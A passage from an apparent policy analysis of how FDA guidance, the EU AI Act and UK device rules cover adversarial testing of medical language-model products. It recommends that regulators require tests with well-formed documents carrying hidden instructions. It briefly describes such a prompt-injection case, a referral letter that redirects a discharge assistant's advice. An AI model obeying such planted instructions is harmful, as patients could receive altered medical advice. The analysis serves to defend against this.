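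FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, sets out what manufacturers should submit before a device goes on sale. It recommends threat modelling, tests with misuse cases and malformed or unexpected inputs, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the product. The penetration test report should give the testers' independence and expertise, the scope, duration and methods of the tests, and the findings. These contents overlap with several items in the proposed set. FDA explains that "should" means recommended, not required, and manufacturers may satisfy the law in another way.

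Two other parts of the guidance apply well to attacks on language models. FDA says manufacturers should describe how an attack could harm many patients at once, for example if someone altered the letter template of a clinic that refers hundreds of patients. FDA also distinguishes security flaws from ordinary defects. A manufacturer might reasonably leave an unlikely defect unfixed, but a security flaw may need fixing because someone could exploit it on purpose.

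FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is more specific about models. It lists "model evasion", in which attackers alter inputs to deceive a model, as a threat, and recommends at least penetration testing and malformed-input ("fuzz") testing. The draft is marked as not for implementation. FDA's guidance agenda puts the final version on its B-list, for documents the agency will publish if resources permit.

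The draft seems to be written for classifiers, since it describes evasion as leading to "incorrect classifications". Its list of threats, which is not exhaustive, does not name prompt injection. A manufacturer could therefore send the discharge assistant many corrupted files, find no crash and report a successful fuzz test. That test would not cover a referral letter with hidden instructions, because the letter is a valid file. A good penetration tester would probably try such a letter, but the draft's list of minimum tests does not specifically call for it.

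Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk when device law requires an outside body to assess the device. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, among the attacks that providers should take measures against. The article does not prescribe red teaming as the way to show resilience.

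The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, explains that legislators rejected a plan to stop those duties from applying directly to devices. Manufacturers will therefore have to comply with both the AI Act and device law.

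Even then, they may not face the full set of duties. The amended text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu allows certain requirements, including those in Article 15, to be limited where device law gives equal or better protection and overall protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. Device law already requires manufacturers to consider information security when they develop software, but only in general terms. The Commission would be wrong to treat that as equivalent to an explicit duty to deal with adversarial inputs.

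The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December 2025, could change the relationship between device law and the AI Act again. It would revise device law more widely and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. Manufacturers planning for 2028 should follow changes to both laws.

Article 55 concerns the general-purpose models underneath medical products. It requires providers of the most capable ones, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to conduct and document adversarial testing. This testing is meant to find large-scale risks, so a provider could meet this duty without testing its model's answers to a pregnant patient's questions about nausea. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in both articles and hope to inform the technical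 standards that will put them into practice.

**United Kingdom.** The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in Great Britain, mainly under regulations from 2002, long before language models. In 2022 it published a programme of reforms for software and AI that included cybersecurity. The EU's dates do not apply there, although a company that sells the same product in both markets must satisfy both regulators. Lee and colleagues do not mention the UK in their claim, so it is not evidence about British rules. A British hospital can ask its supplier which attack tests the supplier submitted to the regulator or to the body that assessed the device.

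### Were Lee and colleagues right about regulators?

Taken literally, Lee and colleagues' claim about Europe was wrong when their article appeared in December 2025. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, already contained a robustness requirement for high-risk systems, and the duty to adversarially test the most capable general-purpose models had applied for four months. In the United States, the binding law covered cybersecurity in general, and the FDA's draft had recommended penetration testing of AI devices since January.

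The claim is much more accurate about what the maker of a medical chatbot must do. FDA's specific recommendations are not binding, and Article 15 will not apply to medical devices until 2028. None of the rules in the table expressly requires a manufacturer to test whether hidden instructions can change its product's medical advice.

Lee and colleagues say that premarket testing therefore fails to detect these vulnerabilities, but their study could not show this. They examined no manufacturer's submission to a regulator, and the six models they tested were general-purpose products, not authorised medical devices.

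Device rules leave a larger gap because they apply only to products that count as devices. *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) reports that FDA had not authorised any language model to support clinical decisions, yet two popular models readily gave the kind of decision support that a regulated device would provide. Stricter testing rules for devices would not protect a patient who asks an ordinary chatbot the same question. A duty on the developer, like the one in Article 55, could cover such chatbots, but only if the testing included medical harm.

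### What regulators should ask for

Regulators could close most of the gap for devices without new legislation. FDA could add prompt injection to the threats in its final AI guidance and recommend tests with well-formed documents that contain malicious instructions. The Commission could keep Article 15's duty on adversarial inputs in full when it decides where device law is equivalent. Both could ask manufacturers to list every source of text a model reads and state which ones an outsider can alter.

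Manufacturers' test reports should contain the same 11 items as a published paper, plus the result of every run. Regulators can see confidential material, so they have no reason to accept a redacted attack or a summary. FDA already recommends that manufacturers submit outside testers' original reports. Regulators should also ask for the instructions testers received and the cases they discarded, since a manufacturer could otherwise get a reassuring result by giving its testers a narrow task.

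Regulators should ask the manufacturer to argue, as in a safety case, why a model's remaining failures are tolerable given who could cause them and who would catch them. A fixed pass mark, such as an attack success rate below 5%, would be a mistake because a manufacturer could meet it by choosing easier attacks, and even a 4% rate might be unacceptable if each failure could kill a patient.

They should also ask how each defence, including filters and warnings, affects ordinary care. FDA's draft already recommends that manufacturers who train a model to resist attacks explain any loss of accuracy.
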